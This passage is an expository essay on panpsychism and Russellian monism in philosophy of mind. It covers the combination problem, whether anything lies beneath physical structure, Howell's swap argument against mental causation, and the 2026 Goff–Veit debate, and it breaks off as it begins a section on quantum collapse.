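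Physicalists also have to explain how particles make up someone who feels, and they have fewer resources for doing so. In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici argues that any theory of mind must explain how experiences combine into one, and suggests that we are ignorant of some key facts about how they do. This is fair, but it helps panpsychists less than it seems to, because they recommend their view as an explanation of what physicalists leave mysterious. According to Sam Coleman's *Combination for Panpsychists*, panpsychism loses that advantage if the step from small experiences to large ones is equally mysterious.

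### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the combination problem by what has to be explained. James's example concerns subjects, the beings who have experiences. If each particle in the woman's brain has its own experience, it is hard to see why the woman should exist as a further subject.

The combination problem also concerns qualities. Lockwood had already found it hard to see how such similar particles could yield such varied experiences. This is even harder to explain on the view that experiences fill the physical roles, because physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties. If one kind of experience underlies each property, there are only a handful of basic kinds of experience.

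Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, finds a further puzzle in the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that a perfume maker starts with an odourless oil so that it will not taint the scent. Suppose that a particle has a trace of redness. If it keeps this trace, redness should taint every experience the particle helps make up, including the smell of a rose. If it loses the trace, the redness cannot help to explain anything. Even pink is puzzling, since it is neither red nor white, and putting a red patch beside a white one does not make a pink one.

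The remaining part concerns structure, and it develops the grain problem that Lockwood had described. Chalmers sets out four claims that cannot all be true:

1. The experiences of particles have the structure that physicists find among particles.
2. The structure of those experiences makes up the structure of human experience.
3. The structure found among particles makes up the structure of the brain.
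4. Human experience and the brain have different structures.

Anyone who thinks experiences fill the physical roles seems committed to the first claim, and anyone who thinks small experiences make up large ones seems committed to the second. Hardly anyone disputes the third. The fourth is the mismatch that gave rise to the grain problem. Chalmers thinks philosophers have paid this argument too little attention and that it is one of the strongest against the view he recommends. The argument also applies to panprotopsychism.

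Coleman gives less weight to the shortage of qualities and the mismatch in structure, because both arise when we match a theory of mind to current physics, which may change. He thinks a theory should first make sense on its own terms, so he treats the question about subjects as more urgent. But loosening the match with physics also weakens the reason for thinking that experience has effects, which was the main attraction of the view.

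### Parts that introspection misses

An ache does not feel like billions of tiny experiences, but it might still consist of them. Pereboom takes from Leibniz the idea that we may fail to notice features of our experiences even when we attend to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a taste can seem perfectly simple even if it consists of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury tastes. All our experiences might have parts that we miss in this way.

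Some panpsychists, such as Goff, cannot easily say this because they hold that attending to a pain shows us what it really is. To get around this, Chalmers suggests that we might learn everything about what it is to feel pain without learning what makes up the pain we have now, since different things might make up the same kind of pain in different creatures.

If Pereboom is right, an ache could have parts we do not notice, but that does not explain how those parts could produce an ache or someone to have it. The example of taste does not explain this either, because its ingredients are already tastes and one person has them all.

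Pereboom does not say that particles have feelings, but he thinks we know too little about their underlying properties to be sure that these could exist without experience. *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties* (2023) argues that his definition already tells us enough to be sure that they could. He defines these properties as ones that a thing has in itself and that do not derive from relations. Each of twelve spheres, for example, is round in itself, and a world could contain those twelve spheres and nothing else, so their roundness does not bring anything else into existence. Likewise, particles could have their underlying properties without any conscious people existing.

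But twelve tennis balls can also form a pyramid, a shape none of them has, if they are stacked the right way, and most defenders of such theories say that arrangement matters too. The 2023 paper contains a separate argument that adding structure does not help, because on Pereboom's definitions structural and non-structural properties necessitate very similar things. Pereboom has good reason to resist this argument, since two ingredients can often produce together what neither produces alone.

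### Bonds between subjects

Goff argues for panpsychism much as Eddington did. He says that since consciousness fills in one part of the physicists' black-and-white outline, we should colour in the rest "with the same pen". To solve the combination problem, he proposes that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, turns several subjects into a further one. James's hundred feelings do not make another because James imagines them only as close together. If they were also bonded, the further feeling might have to exist.

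Physicists describe distance as they describe mass, by the part it plays in the laws, so something may underlie distance as well. The bonding relation is a natural possibility. The most familiar candidate for bonding is the relation between experiences that one person has together, such as the ache in the woman's arm and the sound of her alarm clock.

Chalmers considers this one of the more promising replies, but doubts that it would produce the right number of subjects. Suppose that if one particle's experience is bonded to a second's, and the second's to a third's, all three belong to one subject. Every particle is at some distance from every other, so the whole universe would be a single subject. Suppose instead that there is a separate subject for each bonded pair. A hundred particles form 4,950 pairs, so there would be up to 4,950 subjects, none with anything like a human experience.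 A human subject would require a bond that holds throughout some part of the brain and stops there, and no basic relation in physics seems to behave like that.

One could reply that the bond depends on a more complicated relation, such as how a brain integrates information. But complicated relations are built from simpler ones, so we would have to explain how simple bonds combine into complicated ones. Bonding also does little to explain the variety of qualities we experience. If particles have only a few kinds of experience, a subject who has them all together still has only those few kinds.

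### Qualities that nobody experiences

Coleman avoids the question of how subjects combine by denying that particles are subjects. He thinks particles have qualities like those we experience, but that nobody experiences these qualities until the particles belong to something like a brain. Feigl called this view panqualityism and credited the name to the philosopher Stephen Pepper. Mach, James and Russell held something close to this view in their neutral monist periods.

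Chalmers explains panqualityism with the Garden of Eden. In Eden, we may imagine, apples were simply red, just as they look to us, whether or not anyone was looking. This redness is a quality, and it differs from my experience of it, since I can have the experience without being red. Panqualityists say that particles have simple qualities of this sort, though probably not colours. Because a quality is not an experience, the view is a form of panprotopsychism, but unlike most forms it gives us some idea of what the basic properties are like.

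The best objection is that a quality is distinct from awareness of it. We can conceive of an apple that is red in the Edenic way in a world where no one sees anything. It seems we can also conceive of a brain that contains all the qualities in a person's visual field, arranged as they are in the experience, without anyone being aware of them. If so, qualities and their arrangement do not make up experience. James, a neutral monist, denied that there is any separate awareness, but Chalmers thinks anyone who attends to their experience can tell that this is wrong.

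Coleman instead holds that being aware of a quality is, roughly, being in a state that plays the right role in one's mental life. Chalmers objects that panpsychists and panprotopsychists reject this kind of explanation when physicalists offer it for experience as a whole. Coleman denies that the objection succeeds. He at least needs to explain less than the physicalist does, only how someone becomes aware of red and not where the redness comes from. How much this helps depends on whether awareness was the part that seemed mysterious.

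### One cosmic subject

If small subjects cannot combine into large ones, perhaps the largest subject is the fundamental one. In 2017 Goff took up cosmopsychism, the view that the properties underlying physical structure are experiences of the universe as a whole. A person would then be a part or aspect of the cosmic subject, not something built from particles. The universe's experience might be very unlike ours, so a cosmopsychist need not suppose that the universe has thoughts or plans.

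Chalmers replies that this reverses the combination problem. A cosmopsychist has to explain how one subject gives rise to many, which he thinks is just as hard. The woman does not feel what her neighbour feels, and neither seems to feel what the universe feels. If we can conceive of a hundred subjects without a further subject, we can also conceive of the universe having its experience without any people having theirs. Some idealists have said that each of us is the cosmic subject, but then the woman and her neighbour are the same subject and should have the same experiences.

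The mismatch in structure also remains. If the universe's experience has the structure that physicists find in the universe, nothing in it obviously resembles one person's experience of looking out of a window.

### Emergence, by law or by entanglement

James had allowed that a law might produce a hundred-and-first feeling when the other hundred came together. Emergent panpsychists accept such laws, and they avoid the combination problem because on their view nothing has to combine. But they must explain what the new experience does. The American philosopher Gregg Rosenberg holds that larger subjects have a small influence on the particles in them, so he has to give up causal closure.

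Mørch instead holds that the woman's experience is the inner nature of a large physical system in her brain, and that this system does the causing because it is more basic than its parts. She also argues that the emergence is intelligible and not just a brute law. Chalmers asks how a whole can be more basic than the parts that produce it. He also finds it odd that a particle would have effects of its own in a stone but not in a brain, although it is exactly the same in both.

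Quantum mechanics offers a case in which something like this happens. Physicists can prepare two electrons in what they call a singlet state:

singlet = (up, down − down, up) / √2

The first word in each pair describes one electron and the second describes the other. If physicists measure both along the same axis, they always find one up and one down. The pair therefore has a definite total spin of zero, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own before the measurement. Physicists call the electrons entangled. Describing a state of n such particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, or 1,024 for ten particles, and most of these numbers do not come from descriptions of the individual particles.

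In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, the physicist Rodolfo Gambini (2025) bases a solution on this. He proposes that when two very simple subjects become entangled, they merge into one and lose their separate identities. This leaves no longer many subjects to combine, and no small qualities to affect the large ones. He thinks the merged system has only global properties, which would explain why experience seems smooth. Although he calls this panprotopsychism, he does not hold that the parts make up the whole, so in Chalmers's terms it is closer to emergent panpsychism.

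Gambini draws on a model by the physicist Matthew Fisher, in which clusters of calcium and phosphate called Posner molecules remain entangled in the brain and influence when neurons fire. The subject itself would choose among the possible outcomes, and its choice would have effects because quantum mechanics does not fix the outcome in advance.

He says the proposal depends on evidence nobody yet has. Experimenters would have to find robust entangled states in the brain and show that these states are coupled to the firing of neurons. To connect such a state with experience, they would also have to show that it changes when a person's experience changes.

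Even that discovery would not settle the matter, since a physicalist could welcome it and say that the entangled state is just another brain process. Chalmers raised other doubts about an earlier version of the idea. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics the whole universe is entangled, which leads back to a single cosmic subject, and on others regular collapses tend to destroy the kind of entanglement needed. His greatest worry was again structure, because a brain's quantum state looks no more like a human visual field than its neurons do. Gambini suggests that evolution shaped the structure of our perceptions because that structure helps us survive. This might explain why a match between the two structures would be useful, but he does not derive the structure of any experience from a quantum state.

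### Mary and the protophenomenal facts

Panprotopsychists do not need to explain how subjects combine, but they must explain how things without experience can make up an experience such as an ache. Strawson and Goff press this problem with Jackson's story of Mary, who learns all of physics from black-and-white lectures. Even if the lectures also covered every fact about the special properties of particles, it seems that she would still not know what it is like to see red. Panprotopsychists say that she could work it out, and that this distinguishes their view from ordinary physicalism.

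The American philosopher Torin Alter answers that the two sets of lectures may not be alike. In her room, Mary can learn every fact about structure because scientists can state them fully in colourless language. The special properties are not structural, so perhaps no lecture in that language could fully convey what they are. If so, Mary does not know all the facts about them before she leaves, and the story does not rule out that someone who knew them all could work out what red looks like.

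This is a reasonable reply to the argument as it stands, though it works by making the properties harder to know about. If it is right, we cannot describe them, learn about them in a lecture or recognise them in our own experience. Alter has shown that the objection does not refute panprotopsychism, but not that such properties exist.

In Chalmers's corresponding story about panpsychism, Mary learns what it is like to be a quark, perhaps by having the experience herself, and then has to work out what it is like to see red. He thinks we know too little about what a quark might feel to say whether she could. He is inclined to think that combining subjects is the harder problem, which favours panprotopsychism, but he is far from certain.

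### Whether the old dispute has moved

In *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, the American philosopher Amy Kind describes a dualist and a physicalist who both adopt Russellian monism. The dualist, unhappy that she cannot explain how aches move arms, decides that phenomenal properties fill the physical roles. The physicalist, unhappy that she has no good answer to the zombie argument, decides that something non-phenomenal fills them. Both are now content and seem to have met in the middle, but the dualist still thinks that consciousness is a fundamental part of the world, and the physicalist still disagrees.

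Philosophers usually distinguish four versions of Russellian monism, according to whether what fills the roles is phenomenal, protophenomenal, neutral or physical. Kind argues that there are only two. Protophenomenal properties are by definition not phenomenal, so they must be either neutral or physical. And if a neutral property is part of the nature of ordinary physical objects and is not fundamentally mental, she sees no reason not to call it physical. That leaves the division between phenomenal and non-phenomenal, which was the original dispute. Kind claims only that Russellian monism does not get us past that division, not that it is false.

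Alter and Coleman reply that Russellian monism gives philosophers a more productive framework for discussing whether consciousness is fundamental, and that no one should have expected it to settle the question.

This is partly right, because Kind's two philosophers now agree on more than they did. Both think that structure alone does not produce an ache, and that an ache can move an arm without any gap in physics. They also have new disagreements, such as whether subjects can combine. But the argument about Mary supports Kind. Someone who thinks that Mary could not work out what red looks like from facts about neurons will probably say the same about facts about any other property that has no feel.

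Chalmers has not settled on Russellian monism. In 2013 he divided his confidence about equally between it and substance dualism, the view that the subjects of experience are themselves fundamental things. Substance dualists do not have to explain how subjects are made of simpler things, but they have to add a great many fundamental things to the world and explain how these affect matter. He thought that a reasonable solution to the combination problem for either panpsychism or panprotopsychism would immediately make that view the most promising answer to the mind-body problem.

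## Whether anything lies beneath structure and whether it could act, 2007 to 2026

Panpsychists and panprotopsychists disagree about whether an electron feels anything, but they agree that something fills the role of its charge and accounts for the way it repels other electrons. Critics suspect that there may be nothing beneath the structure physicists describe, or that there may be something whose nature makes no difference to how anything moves. In the second case, the woman's ache would have no physical effects, as epiphenomenalists believe.

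### Relations with nothing underneath

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that the world is fundamentally a structure of relations, with no basic things that have natures of their own. They think philosophers should learn what exists from current science and distrust their intuitions about what must exist.

Some support for this view comes from the history of physics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic medium. Physicists later gave up the medium but kept his equations. If that pattern is typical, the equations are the part of a theory that lasts. This is a good reason to think physicists discover structure, but they could discover it whether or not anything else exists.

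Quantum mechanics gives more direct support. One person is taller than another because each has a certain height. The spins of two electrons in a singlet state are opposite, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own. So some relations do not derive from what each thing is like in itself. The electrons might still have natures of their own, and the pair might have a nature that neither electron has alone.

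Alyssa Ney, a philosopher of physics, argued in 2015 that Russellian monists have not shown that physics leaves anything out. They start from the claim that physicists describe the basic features of the world only in terms of relations. Ney distinguished four readings of this claim and concluded that none gives a good reason to add anything to the physical description. The claim is also not obvious, because people usually count mass, charge and shape as properties a thing has in itself. Russellian monists reply that a ball has its shape only because its parts stand in certain relations, and that physicists specify mass only by how a thing responds to forces.

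Many people still find a world of pure structure hard to believe in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers calls such views respectable but thinks they seem to leave the world "devoid of substance or qualities". If charge is only a tendency to repel other things that have the same tendency, it is unclear what has the tendency. Structuralists also need some particular relation, such as causation, to escape Newman's objection to Russell.

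Russellians often point out that a glass cannot simply be fragile, because something about it must make it fragile. But what makes it fragile is the way its molecules hold together, which is more structure. In every familiar example, the tendency likewise rests on structure. These examples suggest that tendencies have explanations, but the Russellian needs an electron's tendencies to rest on something other than structure.

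A person can accept that charge must have a filler without being a Russellian monist. Goff notes that a physicalist can accept fillers because tendencies in general need them, without giving them any special character to explain consciousness. A filler might also be a power to produce experiences in creatures with brains, in which case the physical world could have existed without anyone feeling anything.

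### Fillers that nobody can identify

David Lewis thought that something fills the roles that physics describes but that nobody can find out what. He argued for this in a paper published in 2009, after his death. Suppose that physics is finished and that its final theory names each basic property, such as charge. We can rewrite the theory without the names, claiming only that there are some properties that do what charge, mass and the rest do. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Everything that physicists could observe follows equally from both versions.

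Lewis held that two of the basic properties could have traded places, each doing what the other does, because the same property could have been governed by different laws. The rewritten theory would still be true and every observation would be the same, so we cannot tell by observation which arrangement is ours. We know that some property fills the role of charge, but not which one. This did not trouble Lewis, who saw no reason to expect that people could know everything.

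Russellian panpsychists have to make an exception. They think the woman knows at least one filler, or something made up of fillers, because she feels the ache. In *Two Challenges That Categorical Properties Pose to Physicalism*, Schroer examines the drawbacks of this exception. His argument develops an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker and concerns categorical properties, whose natures are distinct from the powers they happen to give.

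Suppose two feelings, A and A′, have exactly the same effects. If the woman notices her feelings through their effects on her, she cannot tell A from A′. She would therefore not fully grasp what her ache is, even if no such pair exists. Similarly, someone who knows water only by its look and taste could not distinguish it from the imaginary liquid XYZ, and so does not grasp what water is, even if there is no XYZ.

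She can escape this conclusion only if she is aware of the ache directly and not through its effects. Philosophers call this acquaintance, and Chalmers relied on something like it when he argued that the ache is part of the woman's thought about it. Schroer admits that he cannot prove that acquaintance is nonphysical, but he finds it mysterious how any physical relation could provide it. Making a feeling a physical part of a thought does not explain why anyone is aware of it, because thoughts have many properties that nobody notices.

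Schroer's argument is awkward for Russellians who want to be physicalists. They can remain physicalists if they agree with Lewis that we are ignorant of all the fillers, but then they lose Eddington's reason for connecting the fillers with experience, which was that we know one of them from the inside.

### If physicists could describe the fillers

Russellian monists hold that something underlies the structure physicists describe and also makes up consciousness. Ney argued against them by attacking their claim that physicists can describe only structure, but their view does not imply that claim.

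If physicists one day found a way to describe the nature of charge as well as its effects, Russellian monism would not be false. If anything, it would be in a better position, because people could check whether an ache follows from the newly described properties.

The zombie argument also does not depend on the claim that physicists describe only structure. If it works, it shows that structure alone does not guarantee experience, whether or not physicists describe anything more.

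This is a good defence against Ney, because a critic cannot refute a theory of mind by refuting a claim about physics that the theory does not need. It does not help against Ladyman and Ross, who deny that anything underlies the structure. It also leaves Russellians with less evidence. If present physics describes more than structure, it is less clear that its descriptions have a gap for fillers to close, and the case for fillers depends more on intuitions about zombies and Mary.

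### The swap

Defenders of panpsychism often stress that it does not conflict with physics. In "Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?", a 2019 post on his blog *Conscience and Consciousness*, Goff compares physics with an economist's equations. The equations contain a symbol for labour but leave out what work is like. The symbol already refers to actual work, so work does not have to be added to the model. Goff thinks the word "mass" likewise refers to a form of consciousness.

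This would ensure that consciousness causes things, since mass does. But the woman thinks her arm moved because of how the ache *felt*, which is a stronger claim. Robert Howell argues that Russellian monists cannot support that claim.

Suppose that a simple feeling, Q1, fills the role of negative charge in our world, and a different feeling, Q2, fills it in another world. Coulomb's law holds in both worlds, so every particle moves in the same way, and so does the woman's arm. Whether the filler feels like Q1 or Q2 seems to make no difference to the motion.

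Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, makes the argument with three possible worlds. His two fillers are the feelings of seeing red and green, and his second role is a property connected with spin.

| World | What fills the role of negative charge | What Q1 does there |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | Q1 | Makes particles repel as negative charges do |
| Swapped | Q2 | Fills the role connected with spin |
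| Mixed | Q1 in some particles, Q2 in others | Makes particles repel as negative charges do |

Particles with Q1 feel the same in our world as in the swapped world but behave differently. In the mixed world, particles with Q1 and particles with Q2 feel different but behave the same. Howell concludes that whatever makes particles alike in behaviour is not what makes them alike in feeling. A red brick can break a window, but not because it is red. In the same way, Q1 may cause electrons to move apart, but not because of how it feels.

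Russellian monists have three replies to the ordinary form of the problem, in which a feeling and a physical property compete to explain the same movement. They can say that there is only one property, which physicists know by its effects. They can say that the physical cause is incomplete without its filler. Or they can say that the filler and the role do not compete, just as a thing's being scarlet does not compete with its being red. Howell thinks all three replies overlook the same problem, because even if there is only one property, we can still ask which aspect of it causes the movement.

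Howell considers the objection that the argument would prove too much. By the same reasoning, Barack Obama would have lacked the powers of a president, because in another possible world Mitt Romney won the election and had them instead. Howell agrees that Obama had these powers, but points out that he did not have them simply because he was Obama, since he might have lost. Howell claims only that Q1, likewise, does not have its powers simply because it is Q1.

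If how particles' feelings feel makes no difference to what they cause, then how a person's ache feels, if it consists of those feelings, can make a difference only if new powers emerge in the brain. Such powers would violate causal closure, which Russellian monism was supposed to preserve. Panprotopsychists face the same problem, according to Howell, because one can swap the protophenomenal properties they posit just as easily.

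### Replies to the swap

Torin Alter and Sam Coleman reply that a cause does not have to guarantee its effect in every possible world. A spark can light gas in our world even though it would not under different laws of nature, and even though a match could also have lit it. So Q1 can cause electrons to repel each other even though Q2 might have done so instead.

Howell could answer that the spark and the match both work by being hot, whereas Q1 and Q2 seem to have nothing relevant in common. But two causes can produce the same effect through different properties, as when acid eats through a steel bar because of its chemistry and a saw cuts through it because of its teeth. Q1 and Q2 could likewise each produce repulsion through its own feel, given the laws that govern it.

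A more serious objection is that the reply weakens the case for fillers. Russellians hold that something about an electron must account for its tendency to repel. Howell asks why we should not also look for something about Q1 that accounts for why it gives the electron this tendency. If a law can simply connect Q1 with repulsion, a law could also connect the electron with repulsion, and Q1 would be unnecessary. The reply does allow feelings to be relevant. But under other laws, the feeling that drives things apart might have pulled them together, so how it feels still does not explain why it has one effect and not the other.

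Hedda Hassel Mørch replies that feelings have certain powers necessarily. On her view, pain makes whoever feels it try to avoid it because of what pain is like. A patient may sit still for a dentist, but only because another motive is stronger. If she is right, a world in which pain by itself attracted people is impossible, so Howell cannot move feelings from one role to another as he likes.

Goff (2026), in *Rest in Peace John Heil*, connects Mørch's view with the philosopher John Heil's, which held that qualities and powers are the same properties. For Heil, a ball's roundness and its tendency to roll would be one property. Heil was not a panpsychist, so someone can accept this account of properties without thinking that particles feel anything.

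Howell concedes that necessary powers would answer his argument, but he doubts that Russellian monists are entitled to them. They usually reject ordinary physicalism because they can conceive of the body without the feeling and conclude that the body could exist without it. Since Descartes, people have also claimed to conceive of the feeling without the body. If Russellians say that pain without its usual effects only seems conceivable, or that it is conceivable but impossible, physicalists can say the same about zombies.

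Mørch can partly answer this. It is easy to imagine something that withdraws from a flame without feeling pain, but much harder to imagine someone who feels terrible pain, has no competing motive and is not inclined to make it stop. Some patients with brain damage report pain that does not bother them, a condition called pain asymbolia. Mørch's defenders can say that what these patients feel has lost its unpleasantness, and that the unpleasantness is what has the power.

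Pain and pleasure are the best cases for Mørch's view, however. What the experience of red would make someone do is far from clear, and nobody can describe a feeling that would have to push electrons apart exactly as Coulomb's law requires. Her view makes it intelligible that an ache moves an arm, but to account for charge, one has to assume that simpler feelings have suitable powers too.

William Robinson, an American philosopher who defends epiphenomenalism, argues that even if the feelings of particles have real effects, a whole experience does not inherit the powers of its parts. Chalmers had said that an ache gets its effects from the simple experiences in it, as a billiard ball gets its effects from its particles. But a mosaic presses on the floor with the weight of its tiles, and the face they show adds nothing to the pressure. In the same way, the small feelings in the woman's brain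 may push and pull particles, but the fact that they add up to something that hurts may make no further difference.

A panpsychist could avoid Robinson's difficulty by giving the whole experience powers of its own. In his tribute to Heil, Goff describes moving in a related direction. Heil thought that a party is nothing over and above what the guests do, because their dancing and drinking make it true that there is a party. Goff long tried to persuade Heil that minds are different. He now thinks that conscious particles bring his mind into being but that his mind does not reduce to them. This view avoids the mosaic problem but again raises the question of how a mind can do anything that the particles are not already doing.

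### A lucky match

An older form of this worry does not depend on any theory of particles. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but does not need. William James replied in "Are We Automata?" (1879) that if feelings did nothing, only luck could explain why harmful things hurt and useful things feel good.

If feelings have effects, natural selection can explain why pleasure tends to accompany what helps an animal survive. James repeated this argument in *The Principles of Psychology*, where he imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the enjoyment led it to put its head under water, it would live for another four or five minutes. But if the enjoyment had no effect, the animal would come up for air however pleasant drowning felt, and selection could not remove its enjoyment of suffocation.

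Philosophers now call the fit between experience and behaviour psychophysical harmony. It includes more than pleasure and pain. For example, people's sincere reports usually match their experiences, and things that look close together can usually be reached in similar ways. Some philosophers, including Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, have used this fit to argue that God exists.

It is difficult to calculate how lucky the match would be. Suppose that the laws of nature had connected each of ten kinds of injury with either a pleasant or an unpleasant feeling, independently and with equal chances. The probability that all ten would be unpleasant is

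(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

But a single law might connect unpleasantness with whatever makes an animal withdraw, and then the chance of this match is one in two. Epiphenomenalists can hope, with Chalmers, for a simple law of this sort, but they would still need to explain why it is more natural than a law connecting pleasantness with withdrawal. If feelings have no effects, nothing about a pleasant feeling makes it less suited to accompany withdrawal.

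Dualists who think that experience affects matter can do better, but not as well as James supposed. If the laws made pain attract animals and pleasure drive them away, selection would favour animals that felt pleasure when they were burned, because the pleasure would make them pull back. The animals would behave just as they do now, but with pleasure and pain reversed. So feelings must have fitting effects, not just any effects, and Mørch's view would guarantee this.

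Panpsychists face the same choice. If the fillers could trade places, as Howell supposes, the small feelings that make up an ache might instead have made up a pleasure, and the arm would still have moved. Their view explains the match only if they add that feelings have their powers necessarily and that an ache keeps suitable powers when it is made up of smaller feelings.

Functionalists can answer the argument most easily. If pain is the state that makes animals avoid damage, pain that attracted them would be a contradiction. Identity theorists fall in between. If an ache is identical to a brain process, it could not have been anything else, so it is not luck that the process feels as it does. But someone who grants that nobody could have deduced which feeling the process is should still be surprised that it turned out to be such a suitable one. The argument is therefore most serious for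 epiphenomenalists and for panpsychists who think the properties that fill physical roles could have been swapped. It favors functionalists, but they have to deny that anyone can really conceive of a zombie.

James's argument has also led some physicists, including Adrian Kent, to ask whether experience has a small effect on matter that known physics omits. Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues similarly against zombies. Someone who looks at the sea and writes that it is blue puts information about an experience into the physical world. Brownstein asks how the information could get there if the experience did nothing.

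He grants that a zombie could write the same sentence, but its particles would have to start in just the right arrangement to produce, by themselves, everything a conscious person does because of what they experience. He calls this fine-tuning and concludes that zombies are statistically unlikely. Experience seems unnecessary in hindsight, because one can always trace the writing to earlier physical states. But he argues that one would not expect particles in an ordinary starting state to produce the right words without guidance.

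Brownstein locates the guidance in quantum mechanics. In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. The wave contains many possible courses of events, which Brownstein compares to branching railway tracks. Experience would act like a switch, sending the particles down one branch without changing how the wave develops. He accepts that the usual rule for calculating quantum probabilities might then be slightly wrong.

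Brownstein's argument assumes what it needs to prove. A physicalist would say that blue light affects the eye, the brain classifies it, and the classification leads to the word "blue". Neurons carry the information in the sentence to the page, which requires no special arrangement of particles beyond the sort of brain that evolution produced. To show that a zombie is improbable, Brownstein would have to find something people write or do that ordinary brain processes would be unlikely to produce. Without that, James's coincidence remains, but it is a coincidence between feelings and behaviour rather than among particles.

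### Whether physicists can state causal closure

Everyone in this dispute tries not to violate causal closure. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, argue that physicists cannot state the principle, because they do not use the distinction between cause and effect.

Newton's law f = ma relates a force to a mass and an acceleration. The equation holds equally well in either direction, since one can calculate the force from the acceleration or the acceleration from the force. But an engineer changes the acceleration by changing the force, and generally not the other way round. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi write this one-way relation as

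a := f/m

which means that f and m set the value of a. They give the example of a thermometer. Heating a room raises the reading, but moving the needle does not heat the room. The laws of physics cover everything that happens in the thermometer, yet they do not mark the temperature as what one has to change.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue against Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher who gave the best-known argument that nonphysical minds would have nothing left to cause. They say Kim treated causal closure as the same thing as determinism, the claim that earlier physical states and the laws fix all the later ones. Physicists can state determinism, they say, but closure is a claim about causes and belongs to a theory of what happens when someone intervenes. Determinism could therefore be true while closure is false.

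Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's Dual-Laws Model describes a system whose higher level selects an equation for the system to satisfy. A feedback mechanism measures how far the lower level is from satisfying it and adjusts the lower level to reduce the error. If the selection changes, the lower level changes too, so the higher level counts as a cause. A physicist could still describe the whole system with ordinary equations and find no extra force in it. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take this to support a version of Donald Davidson's view that mental events are physical events and have effects, although no strict laws govern them when they are described in mental terms.

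They are right that "cause" is not a term in Coulomb's law, and that philosophers often treat closure as if physicists had established it. But one can state the problem without that word. If the earlier state of the woman's brain and body, together with the laws, fixes how her arm moves, then it moves that way whether or not she feels an ache. Much the same holds if they fix only the chance of the movement, because the ache doesn't change that chance. Their model also shows how a higher level of *organisation* can be a cause, which functionalists already believe, but it doesn't show that a feeling can be a cause unless the feeling is that organisation.

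### Goff and Veit, 2026

Walter Veit, a philosopher of science at the University of Reading, thinks Goff's whole approach is a mistake. Goff's argument for panpsychism begins with the idea that physicists tell us only what matter does, which he calls the austerity thesis in LSE's *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*. In *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research* (2023), he adds that scientists can find out which brain activity goes with consciousness, but no experiment can explain why it does, because nobody can observe another person's consciousness.

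Veit replies that scientists need more time. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Veit (2026) writes that it would be absurd to expect them to explain consciousness completely after about 50 years, when they do not yet fully understand a single neuron. In *Panpsychism is a New Form of Creationism*, Veit compares panpsychists with creationists on the grounds that both treat gradual progress as a reason to reject scientific explanation.

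The comparison misses Goff's argument, which is that scientists could learn everything about the brain's behaviour and still leave out what experience feels like. He does not infer from slow progress that they will fail. Anyone who expects the gap to close with time has to answer Chalmers's argument that more facts about structure will yield only more structure.

In February 2026 Veit published an article asking whether science will ever explain consciousness. It drew more than 150 comments, including a five-day argument between Goff and Veit. Goff began by rejecting two claims that Veit had attributed to him. He does not think that people are infallible about their own experience, or that we know the nature of consciousness in every creature from our own case. He also agreed that science has a crucial role. Then he asked whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it is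 like to see red.

Veit answered that a blind scientist could learn *something* about colour experience by studying the physical processes. He thought, for instance, that Donald Griffin and other bat researchers understand much better than most of us what it is like to be a bat. Goff accepted that such a scientist could learn a good deal about the structure of colour experience, and asked again about the quality of red. The two agreed more than their polemics suggest. But Veit's answer did not settle Goff's question, because someone can learn something about an experience without knowing what it is like.

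Veit replied to Goff with a dilemma. If science cannot explain consciousness because it leaves out the intrinsic nature of things, it does not really explain anything else either, such as water or lightning. But if scientists sometimes explain the fundamental nature of things, they might also explain that of consciousness.

The austerity thesis commits Goff to the first alternative, at least for intrinsic natures. He can accept it without much embarrassment. Questions about why ice floats or lightning flashes are about behaviour, and scientists can answer them fully without knowing what fills the role of charge. When the woman asks why her arm aches, she may also be asking about a feeling. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the claim that a feeling is more than anything the brain does, and Veit rejects that claim.

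Veit proposes that we ultimately explain why some things feel bad by asking how such experiences helped animals to survive. A reply under the article objected that this explains where the feeling came from but takes for granted that there is such a feeling. James's argument strengthens the objection, because survival can explain why harmful things feel bad only if feeling bad affects what animals do. Veit can say that it does, because he takes the feeling to be part of how an animal works, but a dualist who accepts closure cannot use his explanation.

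They also disagree about philosophy itself. Veit regards metaphysics that does not start from science as a relic. According to the footnotes2plato post *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial*, he quotes Don Ross's description of metaphysics as an "anti-Enlightenment project" and holds that his materialism follows from our best science. The blog argues that science yields successful models, but that concluding the world contains only what is in them is a philosophical step. Ladyman and Ross take that step when they conclude that there is nothing beneath the structure, and Goff takes a different one when he concludes that consciousness lies beneath it.

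When Veit (2026) published the exchange as *My Debate With Philip Goff* on 2 December, he wrote that he saw no real winner, but that he and Goff had come to understand each other's views better. Neither had changed his mind about the blind neuroscientist. Goff thinks she lacks information about the world, and that a complete science would therefore lack it too, whereas Veit thinks a complete science of colour vision would leave nothing out.

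## Proposals to put consciousness into the equations of physics, 2014 to 2026

Goff and Veit disagree about what a complete science would contain, but neither wants to change the equations of physics. Some physicists and philosophers do. They think experience affects how matter behaves, and most of them look for that effect in quantum mechanics, because physicists still disagree about what happens during a measurement.

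### Superposition and collapse

When physicists measure an electron's spin along a vertical axis, they always find it up or down. Before the measurement, though, the electron can be in a state that combines the two, for example

state = 0.8 · up + 0.6 · down

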